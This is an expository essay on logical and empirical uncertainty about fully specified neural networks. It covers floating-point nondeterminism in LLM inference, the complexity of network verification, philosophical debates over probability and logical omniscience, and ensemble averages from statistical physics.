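# Logical and empirical uncertainty about a fully specified neural network

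## What can still be unknown when the weights and inputs are known

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another through rounds of multiplication and addition, with a simple non-linear step between rounds. The multipliers are called weights, and training adjusts them until the network performs some task well. A large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, has billions of weights. The weights stay fixed once training stops, and anyone who has them and an input can work out the output by arithmetic.

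People assign probabilities to what a fully specified neural network will do, such as a 3% chance that it will misread an image or a small chance that it will answer a dangerous question. Some of this uncertainty comes from missing information about the world, such as what users will type. Some remains even when the weights and inputs are known, because nobody has done the calculation. Philosophers and computer scientists call this second kind logical uncertainty. A calculation has only one answer, so it is unclear what it means to give that answer a probability of 70%, or what would make 70% a better figure than 40%.

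### The forward pass

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, define a network as a graph arranged in layers. The first layer holds the input numbers. Every node in a later layer computes

y = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x's are the outputs of the layer before, the w's are weights, b is one more constant (the bias), and σ is the activation function, the non-linear step. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Working through the layers from input to output is a forward pass.

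*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example small enough to work out by hand. The network has two inputs, set to 1 and 0. The weighted sums at the two hidden nodes are 5 and −1. ReLU keeps the 5 and turns the −1 into 0. The output is a weighted sum of those two values, which is −5, and anyone who repeats the calculation will get the same result.

A language model does the same thing on a much larger scale. Its input is text, cut into pieces called tokens, and the forward pass computes a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. A formula converts these scores into percentages, which are therefore outputs of the calculation and do not measure anyone's doubt about the network. A separate routine, the sampler, then picks a token. When the "temperature" setting is zero, the sampler always takes the top-scoring token, which is called greedy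 decoding. At higher temperatures, it draws a token using a pseudo-random number generator, a program whose entire sequence of draws follows from a starting number, the seed. The scores, temperature, and seed together determine which token it draws.

### What a full specification has to include

Weights, prompt and seed would be enough to determine a model's output if computers did exact arithmetic. But computers store numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so they round the result of nearly every addition. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, gives an example with three significant digits, in which 1230 plus 23.4 is 1253.4, which rounds to 1250. Because of this rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰)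 − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. In a test from the same article, summing one list of eight numbers in different orders produced 102 different totals.

Differences this small can change what a language model writes. The company's researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one of Alibaba's Qwen models 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued by giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

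Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran greedy decoding under 12 combinations of graphics processor (GPU) type, GPU count and batch size (the number of requests a server processes together). For one small reasoning model, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied across the 12 combinations with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in a 16-bit number format. In a 32-bit format it did not vary. When two tokens have nearly equal probabilities, a rounding error can change which one the model picks, and all the text after it can then differ. In one run the model gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while in another it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%.

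Researchers disagree about why the order of additions changes from run to run. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to parallel threads executing in varying order. Thinking Machines rejects that explanation for language models, pointing out that a GPU can repeat the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times and get identical bits. It attributes the changes to batch size instead. The software splits up long sums differently for batches of different sizes, and the batch size varies with the number of other people using the server. When Thinking Machines substituted GPU routines ("kernels") that add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical.

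Later evidence favours this explanation. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that unmodified software reproduces its outputs bit for bit given the same GPU model, weights, software versions, division of work among GPUs, and batch size at each step. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates GPU rounding on an ordinary processor. The program matched the real hardware on all 71 million intermediate values in the attention block of a small Qwen model.

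The split of 992 to 8 comes from batch sizes on the server that the user never learned, though the user may have no better way to treat it than as a biased coin. Runs with the same batch sizes give the same answer, so the variation reflects a gap in the specification and not chance in the network. Cankaya found one exception, in some routines for weights in compressed integer formats. These routines use "atomic" additions, which add partial sums in whatever order the processor's threads arrive, and repeated runs diverged. That order depends on things like memory traffic and clock speed, so a full specification of such a run would have to include the order itself.

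Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, define deterministic inference for a setup in which the weights, the number formats, and every feature of the platform and implementation that can affect a value are fixed. Inference is deterministic if any two requests with the same prompt and initial sampler state produce bit-identical logits at every position that both reach, however the server schedules them. In their tests, with one choice of attention routine, the "deterministic" mode of SGLang, a widely used inference engine, matched on only 3 of 384 comparisons between two ways of processing the same text. Their own engine, Vosti, matched on all 5,488 comparisons, and they back the tests with a machine-checked proof. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also reports kernels whose output for a token does not depend on its place in the batch, though this is the developers' account of their own system.

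Two implementations of the same network can give different outputs even if each is perfectly repeatable. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) discusses this case. Strictly, the same weights under two sets of kernels can define two slightly different functions. A *fully specified network* therefore includes its weights, its input (or a probability distribution over inputs), its exact arithmetic down to the order of additions, and any random seed. Together these determine the output.

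### Logical and empirical uncertainty

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to be uncertain about a computer whose program is known. The input may depend on an unseen coin toss, which can be settled only by looking at the coin. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, which can be settled by calculation alone, given enough time. The first case is *empirical uncertainty*, or uncertainty about which of several possible states the world is in. The second is *logical uncertainty*, or uncertainty about what follows from known facts.

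*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces, for another purpose, an imaginary video-game player called Alexei, who can hold a whole game in his head. He may wonder which game he is playing, but given the game he always knows what a sequence of button presses will do, so his uncertainty is only empirical. Someone with a fully specified network is in nearly the opposite position, because they know exactly which network they have but cannot hold it in their head. Standard probability theory fits Alexei better, since it assumes logical omniscience, the knowledge of every logical consequence of what one knows.

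One thing muddies the distinction a little. Reading a network's output off a screen is an observation, so it might seem to settle an empirical question. But the fact that it reveals is a logical one, which pencil and paper would have revealed too, given enough of both. The computer is serving as a calculator. (Whether the computer malfunctioned is an empirical matter, usually a minor one.)

Most practical cases mix logical and empirical uncertainty, as Garrabrant and colleagues note. Suppose a company has its model's full specification and wants the probability that the next user will receive a harmful answer. Let p(x) be the probability that the next request is x. Let f(x) be 1 if the model's answer to x fails some exact, agreed test for harm, and 0 otherwise. The probability of a harmful answer is the sum of p(x)f(x) over all possible requests. The company needs evidence about its users,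 such as usage logs, to estimate p. In principle, such evidence doesn't help with f, which follows from the specification and the test but still has to be computed.

The Feynman prompt also involves both kinds of uncertainty. The user doesn't know the batch sizes, which is empirical uncertainty, and even if they did, they would still have to carry out the forward passes to learn which birthplace the model outputs. A secret sampling seed also creates empirical uncertainty, but once the seed is published, any doubt about which token it selects is logical.

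### One input, the average, and any input at all

Suppose a fully specified network has 100 inputs, each either 0 or 1, and a yes-or-no output. Someone might ask what it outputs on one particular input, for an average such as the fraction of all inputs that produce a yes, or whether any input produces a yes. The specification fixes all three answers, so doubt about any of them is logical. The amount of computation needed for an exact answer differs enormously among the three questions.

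Computing the network's output for one known input takes one forward pass. Cankaya uses the standard estimate of two arithmetic operations per active weight per token, which leaves out part of the attention calculation. For a network with 100 billion active weights and a text of 6,000 tokens, this gives 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations, which would take a single large server processor a little over a minute at the speed Cankaya assumes.

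The average is harder to compute. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and a machine that tried a billion of them every second would need some 40 trillion years. Marzari and colleagues avoid testing every input separately by repeatedly splitting the input space in half, and they stop splitting a region once a verification program proves that all its points behave alike. For their two-input network, on a grid with steps of 0.01, they find that exactly 8,951 of 10,201 points give a negative output, or 87.7%. They also prove that exact counting is #P-complete, meaning as hard as counting all the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, and report that their exact method becomes intractable on moderately large networks. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) proves that counting is also #P-hard for networks with binary inputs.

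Sälzer and Lange repair flaws in an earlier proof and show that deciding whether any input gives a stated output is NP-complete, even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. A yes is easy to verify by running the network once on a suitable input, but a no requires ruling out every input, and every known method takes exponential work in the worst case. They trace the difficulty to the ReLU nodes, each of which either passes its total through or zeroes it. Once someone fixes which nodes do which, the problem becomes a linear program, which computers solve quickly, but k ReLU nodes allow up to 2ᵏ such patterns.

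The question can be harder for transformers, the family of architectures used in language models. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) prove in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* that it is undecidable in an idealised setting with no limit on input length, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every such network. A deployed model calculates with a fixed number of bits and accepts texts of limited length, and either restriction makes the question decidable. Answering it still takes a very large amount of computation in the worst case.

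All of these results concern the worst case over a whole class of networks. They show that no efficient method is likely to exist that works for every network in the class, but they do not show that any particular trained network is hard to analyse. For example, finding the average output of a network whose final weights are all zero does not take 2¹⁰⁰ runs.

Running the network permanently settles the question about one known input, with little computation. A million runs on different inputs would cover less than one part in 10²⁴ of the 100-input network's possible input combinations. If those inputs are sampled at random, the runs can give a useful estimate of the average, with a margin of error, but the exact figure remains unknown. Even if none of the million runs produces a yes, an untried input still might.

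### A frequency over inputs and doubt about that frequency

For a fully specified network with a stated input distribution and an exact definition of error, "It errs on 3% of inputs" is a mathematical claim, true or false in the same way as a claim about the digits of π, even though it sounds like an expression of uncertainty. Marzari and colleagues call such a fraction the violation rate and remark that it can be read as the probability of a violation. That reading works for an input drawn at random from the stated distribution, because the draw is the only source of randomness. It does not apply to an input one already knows. Their network outputs −5 on the input (1, 0), and someone who has calculated that output learns nothing more about it from the 87.7% violation rate.

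Doubt about whether the error rate is really 3% is a different level of uncertainty from not knowing which input comes next. The two are easy to confuse because they can yield the same number. Suppose one engineer has proved that the rate is 3%, and another thinks it is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. Both give a 3% chance that the next random input will produce an error, but they disagree about the chance of two errors in a row. The first engineer calculates 0.03², or 0.09%, while the second averages 0.01² and 0.05² and gets 0.13%. After seeing one error, the first still gives a 3% chance of an error on the next input, while the second now thinks the higher rate is more likely and gives a 4.3% chance.

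More computation also affects the two engineers' uncertainty differently. A full count would replace the second engineer's even split with a single figure, because that split was logical uncertainty. The first engineer's 3% would not change until that engineer learned the next input.

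## Why standard probability theory leaves no room for doubt about a computation

Under the usual rules of probability, the engineer who split the odds evenly between error rates of 1% and 5% made a mistake, even though the split seems reasonable. The network's specification determines the error rate, so facts the engineer already has rule out at least one of the two figures, and anything ruled out by known facts must have probability zero. The complaint that this is too much to expect of people with limited time to think goes back at least to the British statistician I. J. Good, who wrote about it in 1950.

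### The argument

The argument has three premises.

1. A coherent reasoner, meaning one who obeys the laws of probability, gives probability 1 to whatever follows logically from things the reasoner is certain of.
2. The output of any computation that finishes follows logically from its specification.
3. The reasoner is certain of the specification.

It follows that the reasoner gives the actual output probability 1 and every other output probability 0.

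The premise about coherence follows from the axioms of probability. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, probabilities are never negative, a logical truth has probability 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible claims is true is the sum of their probabilities. If A implies B, then P(B) equals P(A) plus the probability that B is true without A. That second probability can't be negative, so P(B) is at least P(A). Someone certain of A must therefore be certain of B, however long the reasoning from A to B.

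*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it is a theorem of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies it. A coherent reasoner must then be at least as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2.

*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) defines coherence relative to a formal theory such as Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A coherent probability distribution gives every theorem probability 1. If the theory proves that two claims are incompatible, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. The paper notes that Peano Arithmetic can prove the output of any computation that finishes, because a step-by-step record of the run (an execution trace)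 serves as the proof. A coherent distribution therefore gives that output probability 1.

For the two-input network of Marzari and colleagues, the proof that the input (1, 0) gives −5 is a few lines of arithmetic. The proof of a language model's output is also arithmetic, with perhaps 10¹⁵ steps. The model's numbers are strings of bits, so even a rounded addition is a fact about whole numbers. The axioms of probability require a provable statement to have probability 1, however long its proof is.

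A theorem that the philosopher Haim Gaifman published in 1964 helps explain why no room for doubt remains. As *Inductive Coherence* summarises it, every coherent distribution is a weighted mixture of consistent ways of marking every sentence true or false. Each of these serves as a possible world. Every theorem is true in every world, so there is no world where the small network outputs −4, and any choice of weights gives −4 a probability of zero.

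The same argument applies to claims about all of a network's inputs. Running a network on all 2¹⁰⁰ of its inputs is a computation that finishes in principle, so a coherent reasoner has no doubt about the average output or about whether any input produces a yes. Such a reasoner can be uncertain only when no calculation is sure to settle the question. This can happen with idealised transformers that accept inputs of any length. For some of them, no input produces a given output, but Peano Arithmetic cannot prove this. (If it always could, a search through proofs would answer a question that Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange showed to be undecidable.) A coherent reasoner may then assign a probability of 0.7 to the claim that no input produces that output.

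No program can be coherent in this sense, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe coherence as the final state of someone who could think forever. Requiring only that a program's probabilities become coherent eventually is too weak, because the program could still put 99% on the wrong output until the forward pass finished, which wouldn't help anyone who wanted an estimate beforehand.

### The betting argument

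The usual defence of the axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* traces to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is based on bets. Someone who gives a claim a probability of 0.7 is taken to be willing to buy or sell, for 70 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person would accept at their own prices, but that deductive logic alone shows will lose them money. For example, someone who prices "the network outputs 1" and "the network outputs 0" at 60 cents each will pay $1.20 for two tickets that together return exactly $1, a mistake they could have found by adding the two prices.

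Suppose the prices are 70 cents and 30 cents, which add up to $1 as they should, and the network outputs 0. A bookie sells the person the 70-cent ticket and keeps the money. If the output had been 1, a bookie could have bought that ticket for 70 cents and collected $1. Either loss counts as sure because any other output from this network would be logically inconsistent. But the bookie has to know the output to pick a side. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with the objection that, under de Finetti's rules, a bookie needs only one logical fact that the reasoner lacks, so only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe.

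A bookie who has peeked at a coin can also win every time, and nobody concludes that 50 cents was an irrational price for heads. The two cases differ, as a defender of the standard theory can point out, because the coin might have landed the other way for all the bettor knew, whereas what the bettor knew about the network ruled out any other output. But it is hard to see why this difference should matter to someone who had no means of doing the calculation. In both cases the bettor lost to someone with better information. The betting argument is strong against prices of 60 and 60 cents but weak against 70 and 30.

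Leonard Savage had devised one of the standard sets of axioms for personal probability. In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), he remarked that a person made to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if that cost more than the prize. He wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, but suspected that trying to do so would lead to paradox.

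For example, someone might think a network is 50% likely to output 1 on a given input, and be able to buy a ticket for 40 cents that pays $1 if it does. Buying the ticket without running the network has an expected gain of 10 cents. If they run the network first, they buy only if the output is 1, which raises the expected gain to 30 cents (a 50% chance of gaining 60). The run is therefore worth 20 cents, and they should skip it if it costs more. This is ordinary decision theory, but all these values depend on the 50%, which a coherent reasoner who knows the weights isn't allowed to have. For that reasoner the run is worth nothing, because it could only reveal what they already know.

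One repair keeps the betting argument but considers only bookies with limited computing power. Logical induction, the method of Garrabrant and colleagues, requires roughly that no fast betting strategy can make unlimited money against the reasoner at limited risk. In *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, MacFie (2017) uses probability and the theory of algorithms to model fair bets on unproved mathematical statements, and discusses markets whose traders have limited computing resources. MacFie also considers the mathematician Doron Zeilberger's idea of "semi-rigorous proofs", which would support a theorem without making it certain, and argues that such proofs would unavoidably involve some subjectivity.

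### Which premise to give up

Most philosophers who replied to the argument dropped the requirement that a reasoner be certain of every consequence of what they know. Good allowed a probability to change through thinking alone, and called such probabilities "evolving" and later "dynamic". His favourite example was chess, where the rules and the position determine who would win under perfect play, yet a player's estimate of the chances rightly changes during an hour's analysis without any new facts about the world.

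Hacking, in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967), took up Savage's remark and tied the rules to what a person actually knows. A person can know p, and know that p implies q, without knowing q, because they have never put the two together. Hacking's approach requires P(A) to be no greater than P(B) only once the person knows that A implies B. Someone who has the weights but hasn't run the network breaks no rule by being unsure of the output. They do break one if they price 1 and 0 at 60 cents each while knowing that the output must be exactly one of the two.

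Gaifman returned to the problem in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004). His reasoner assigns probabilities over a limited set of sentences, linked by a limited set of inferences, and the laws of probability hold within those limits. The probabilities may have to change when the reasoner adds a sentence or an inference, so they are always relative to the sentences and inferences the reasoner is using.

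These proposals permit doubt about a computation but don't determine how much, which is less than most people want from them. Hacking's rules allow a probability of 0.01 for the network's output as readily as 0.7. Garrabrant and colleagues make this complaint about the whole approach, because dropping the constraint until someone proves the implication leaves open what the probability should be in the meantime.

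Another proposal is that the engineer is unsure what a certain computer will print, which is a physical event like any other, rather than unsure about the arithmetic. Good used a device of this kind, the Statistician's Stooge, an assistant who knows more than he reports, so that the statistician can treat the report as a random quantity. The proposal has some appeal, since people do settle bets about networks by checking a computer's output.

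Treating the engineer's 0.7 as a probability about what the machine will print fails when the computer is reliable. Suppose the engineer is sure that the machine prints the network's true output with probability 0.999999. A coherent engineer who knows the specification must then give "it will print 1" a probability of at least 0.999999 if the true output is 1, and at most 0.000001 if it is 0. Neither is close to 0.7. Possible hardware faults account for only one part in a million, so the rest of the doubt must concern the arithmetic. The engineer could get back to 0.7 by setting the specification aside and reasoning only that some machine is about to print a 0 or a 1, but this would violate the principle of total evidence, which requires a reasoner to use everything they know. *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2019) finds the same fault in the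 Stooge.

An engineer can also wonder what fraction of 2¹⁰⁰ runs would produce a yes, even though no machine will ever finish them and there will be no printout. Asking instead what a machine *would* print if it ran for 40 trillion years without a fault returns to the original question, because arithmetic alone determines what a faultless machine would print.

Seidenfeld and colleagues keep all three premises, as they had in *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?* (2012). They take Savage's challenge to be how to represent uncertainty so that a person can learn just by thinking or computing. They openly accept that a person who doubts a theorem is incoherent, and they measure the incoherence by the size of the sure loss relative to the sums at stake. For example, someone willing to buy or sell a $1 ticket on "the network outputs 1" for 70 cents can be made to lose 30 cents if the output is 1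 and 70 cents if it is 0. Treating incoherence as a matter of degree fits people better than a verdict of rational or irrational. The drawback here is that the loss depends on the output, so nobody can work out how incoherent their price is without first running the network.

The argument is valid, and its premises about computations and about the specification look secure. The remaining premise is that a reasoner is certain of every logical consequence. This fairly describes an ideal reasoner, but it is unreasonable to require of anyone with a finite computer. If we drop this premise, we need another account of what a probability of 0.7 means.

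### Four things "probability 0.7" could mean

Let 1 and 0 stand for the two possible outputs of the network with 100 yes-or-no inputs. An engineer picks one input that nobody has run and says that the network outputs 1 on it with probability 0.7.

This could describe the engineer's betting rate, meaning that 70 cents is the price at which they would buy or sell the ticket, given the computing time available. Two engineers who give different prices may then both be correct, because each is describing the bets they would accept. Either price could change after another afternoon of calculation.

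The probability could instead be a frequency, such as the network outputting 1 on 70% of all its inputs. This is a fact about the network, whatever anyone believes. The difficulty is choosing the reference class, the set of cases to count. The output might be 1 on 70% of all inputs but on only 20% of those that activate a certain hidden node, and the input in question belongs to both groups. It also belongs to the group containing only itself, where the frequency is 0 or 1.

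On a third reading, 0.7 is the degree of support that the known arguments give to the claim. For example, an engineer might have noticed that the output node has a large positive bias that few inputs could outweigh. Two people with the same arguments should reach the same number, and if someone finds a better argument, the number can change without the old one having been a mistake. This reading needs a rule for turning arguments into numbers, which the axioms don't provide.

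Finally, the engineer may mean that 0.7 belongs to a series of forecasts in which nobody limited to a stated amount of computation could find a systematic error. The claim has to cover a series because a single outcome can't refute a forecast of 0.7.

Suppose the hidden node is active on a fifth of inputs, and the output is 1 for 20% of those inputs and 82.5% of the rest. The overall frequency is then 70%, so an engineer who always says 0.7 will be well calibrated across all inputs. But anyone who checks the node can bet against the engineer and win steadily. An engineer who knows about the node also has reason to say something near 0.2 whenever it is active. So 0.7 can be a sincere betting rate and the correct overall frequency, yet fail to reflect the available arguments and fail a test that takes little computation. Garrabrant and colleagues list calibration and resistance to exploitation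 as separate requirements on good reasoning, and this forecast meets the first but not the second.

### What a justification would have to provide

None of the four readings explains why the figure should be 0.7 and not 0.4. People have offered several grounds for such figures: averages over many random networks, the random appearance of trained weights, limits on an observer's computing power, records of past runs, and arguments from a network's structure. These grounds are hard to compare directly because they often support different claims.

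It helps to ask which class of cases a probability describes. The class might be all the networks that a certain random procedure could produce, all inputs to one network, or a long list of mathematical claims. For example, Garrabrant and colleagues say that a good reasoner should assign about 10% probability to a remote digit of π being a 7 if no efficient way of guessing such digits exists. Few people would dispute the class in this example, which is the digits of π. For an input to a trained network, the choice of class is usually open to dispute, and the probability may depend heavily on it.

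Grounds for a probability also differ in what they guarantee about the class of cases they cover. A million runs on randomly chosen inputs give the fraction of 1s to within about 0.1 percentage points, 19 times out of 20, though this guarantee concerns only the average. The criterion in *Inductive Coherence* has a much wider scope but guarantees less. If a fast program can list an endless series of true claims about computations, the reasoner's probabilities for those claims must approach 1. The criterion sets no deadline for this, so a reasoner could satisfy it and still be badly wrong about the first billion claims.

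The hardest question is usually whether the guarantee applies to the particular network being studied. A theorem true of 99.9% of the networks in some class is informative about this one only if there is reason to think it isn't among the other 0.1%. It may be, because someone chose it for the task it was trained to do and didn't draw it at random from the class. Running the network leaves no uncertainty about the result, so other grounds for belief are useful only if they take less computation than the calculation they replace, whether that is one forward pass or 2¹⁰⁰ of them.

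## Treating the network as a typical member of an ensemble

It is sometimes easy to calculate an average over all the networks that a random procedure could produce, even when finding the average output of any one of them would take 2¹⁰⁰ runs. Physicists have used such averages since the nineteenth century. A glass of water contains about 10²³ molecules, too many to track individually, so physicists assign a probability to each possible arrangement of the molecules and calculate large-scale quantities such as pressure from those probabilities (Aubin 2020, *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning*). This probability distribution is called an *ensemble*. For neural networks, an ensemble is a probability distribution over networks, and the network under study is treated as one draw from it.

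This works for water because the fluctuations of its many molecules mostly cancel. Scardecchia (2025), in *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics*, gives the usual rule that the energy of a system with N parts fluctuates by about 1/√N of its average value. For 10²³ molecules, that is roughly three parts in a trillion.

An ensemble also allows claims about typical networks, unlike the hardness results of Sälzer and Lange, which concern the worst network in a class. Ariosto (2024), in *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks*, considers this focus on typical networks the main attraction of the physics approach, because worst-case theorems must cover pathological networks that nobody would encounter in practice.

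### From the ensemble to one network

The argument from an ensemble to a particular network has two premises. The first, concentration, is that the quantity of interest takes nearly the same value in almost every network in the ensemble. The second, typicality, is that the network under study is not one of the exceptions. If both are true, the ensemble's value is approximately right for this network.

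Physicists call a quantity that concentrates in this way *self-averaging*. In Aubin's definition, the probability that the quantity differs from its ensemble average by more than any fixed amount goes to zero as the system grows. *Statistical field theory for neural networks* (Helias and Dahmen, 2019) uses a version that also applies to finite systems, which only requires the variation between networks to be small compared with some tolerance, such as measurement accuracy. This version is more useful to an engineer, since a theorem about infinitely large networks gives no margin of error for one with 256 nodes. Helias and Dahmen add that anyone who models a real network of neurons as a randomly connected one implicitly assumes self-averaging.

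The same system can have some quantities that self-average and others that don't. Aubin expects quantities that add up contributions from very many parts to self-average, and gives correlations as a common exception. A standard argument for self-averaging is that a material can be divided into large blocks that barely affect each other, so the total is nearly a sum of independent terms. This argument fails when every part interacts with every other part. In a neural network, each node usually interacts with every node in the neighbouring layers, so self-averaging needs a separate proof.

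An *annealed average* averages over both random weights and inputs, so it describes the ensemble. A *quenched average* holds the weights fixed and averages only over inputs, so it describes one network. If a quantity self-averages, the annealed average is a good substitute for the quenched one.

Physicists also use "annealed" and "quenched" for two ways of averaging a partition function, a weighted sum over all the states of a system. The annealed calculation averages the partition function over the random ingredients and then takes the logarithm, while the quenched calculation takes the logarithm first. The annealed result is always at least as large as the quenched one, and it can be much larger because, as Scardecchia explains, the partition function usually fluctuates exponentially with the size of the system. A few rare systems can then dominate its average. Rare networks can dominate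 an average count of failures in the same way. If one network in 1,000 fails on a million inputs and the rest never fail, the ensemble average is 1,000 failures per network, although no network has exactly 1,000 failures.

A more basic problem with the typicality premise is that an engineer who has the weights knows exactly which network it is. Treating it as a random draw means setting aside known facts, as Good did with his Stooge. This does little harm if almost any weights would lead to the same answer, but whether this network is an exception depends on its weights.

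### One mean that self-averages and one that does not

The figures in the following two examples are the author's own calculation. Take a single ReLU node with n inputs and no bias. Draw each weight independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a common starting point for training ReLU networks, and let the inputs be independent standard normal variables. With the weights held fixed, the weighted sum is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation |w|, the length of the weight vector. ReLU replaces the negative half with zeros, which gives

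mean output = |w| / √(2π).

This is a quenched average, because it depends on the weights. But |w|² is a sum of n independent terms that average 2/n each, so |w| is usually close to √2 and the mean output is close to 0.56. The mean output's relative spread across networks is about 1/√(2n), which is 4.4% for n = 256 and 0.7% for n = 10,000. Because this spread shrinks as n grows, the mean output self-averages. Someone who knew only that n was 256 could guess 0.56 and be within 10% for about 98% of networks.

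If n of these nodes feed into an output node that takes a weighted sum of their values, with new random weights v₁, …, vₙ, also of variance 2/n, the annealed average of the output is 0, because each v is as likely to be negative as positive. For one particular network, however, the mean output is roughly 0.56 × (v₁ + … + vₙ). The sum in brackets has variance 2, so the network's own mean has a standard deviation of about 0.8 across the ensemble, however large n is. The ensemble's value of 0 is therefore a poor description of a typical member, even when the network is wide.

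The difference affects the probability of a positive output. In such a wide network, the output varies across inputs in a roughly normal way around the network's own mean, with a standard deviation of about 1.17. A network whose mean is 0.8 gives a positive output on about 75% of inputs, and one whose mean is −0.8 does so on about 25%. Across the ensemble, the figure is 50%. Like the engineer who always said 0.7, an engineer who always says 50% is well calibrated across newly drawn networks, but anyone who has run this particular network a few dozen times could easily make better predictions about it.

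A general identity explains why the two examples differ. For any two inputs, a network's outputs have some covariance as the weights vary across the ensemble. Averaged over pairs of inputs chosen independently at random, this covariance equals the variance, between networks, of the network's mean output (provided that the ensemble average is the same for every input, as it is here). The mean therefore self-averages if outputs on different inputs are nearly uncorrelated. In the second example they are correlated, because the hidden nodes never output negative numbers, so if a network's v's add up to a positive number, they push its output upwards on every input.

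### When outputs on different inputs become independent

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, work out when this happens in deep random networks. They draw the weights from a normal distribution, with the variance set so that signals neither grow nor shrink on average from one layer to the next. They build on a known result about infinitely wide networks. Each node adds up many small random contributions, so its values on any fixed set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution as the weights vary, which makes the network a Gaussian process. Its covariances determine everything about it, and outputs that are uncorrelated are also independent.

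It is therefore enough to follow one number, the correlation k between a node's values on two different inputs. If k is the correlation in one layer, the correlation in the next is

C(k) = E[σ(z₁)σ(z₂)] / E[σ(z)²],

where E means an average, σ is the activation function, and z₁ and z₂ are standard normal variables with correlation k. To see what happens over many layers, Dunbar and Aaronson write σ as a sum of Hermite polynomials (1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on), which are uncorrelated with each other when z is normal. This turns C into a power series,

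C(k) = c₀ + c₁k + c₂k² + …,

in which no coefficient is negative and the coefficients add up to 1. The constant term c₀ is E[σ(z)]² / E[σ(z)²]. If the activation function has a non-zero average on normal inputs, c₀ is positive, and two inputs that start out uncorrelated become correlated after one layer. If the average is zero, they stay uncorrelated.

Dunbar and Aaronson prove that for any non-linear activation function, applying C repeatedly brings every starting correlation strictly between −1 and 1 to the same final value. That value is 0 exactly when the activation function has zero mean on normal inputs. In that case C has a slope below 1 at zero, so the correlation shrinks exponentially with depth. (A purely linear activation function has C(k) = k, and correlations never change.)

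The function tanh meets the condition because its S-shaped curve is symmetric about zero, but ReLU does not, since its outputs are never negative. ReLU's c₀ is 1/π, or about 0.32, and its final value is 1, so a very deep random ReLU network gives nearly the same output on inputs of the same size. Subtracting 1/√(2π), about 0.40, from ReLU gives it zero mean and makes correlations fall with depth instead of rising. By the author's own calculation from the formula for C, a correlation of 0.5 rises to 0.61 and then 0.68 over two ReLU layers, but falls to 0.43 and then 0.36 over two layers of the shifted version. Subtracting a constant also works in the two-layer example, where the weighted sums are larger and the right amount is 0.56. With n = 256, this reduces the typical size of the network's own mean from 0.8 to about 0.035.

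Real networks have finite width n, which adds corrections of order 1/n. The correlations shrink exponentially with depth, so the width generally has to grow exponentially with depth to make the corrections equally small. For a network of reasonable size, the theorem therefore shows only that the dependence between outputs is polynomially small, whereas random circuits built from reversible logic gates are known to have exponentially small dependence. The derivation also uses an approximation from physics that drops terms of order 1/n², which Dunbar and Aaronson assume stay small.

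For an average over inputs, a polynomially small dependence is often good enough. If outputs on different inputs have a correlation of 0.01, a network's mean output over inputs varies between networks by only a tenth as much as a single output does. It's less clear that this is enough for a claim about all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs together, where tiny dependences could add up. For one known input, the theorem is almost no help. The output is still normal with mean zero across the ensemble, so the probability that it is positive is 50%, the same as we would assign without the theorem.

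### Which ensemble a trained network belongs to

Dunbar and Aaronson's networks have not been trained, and the purpose of training is to make a network unlike them. If a random network answered 100 yes-or-no questions as if by flipping a fair coin, the probability of it getting at least 90 right would be about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, by this report's calculation. A trained network that scores that well is an extremely atypical member of the ensemble of starting weights, whatever its individual weights look like.

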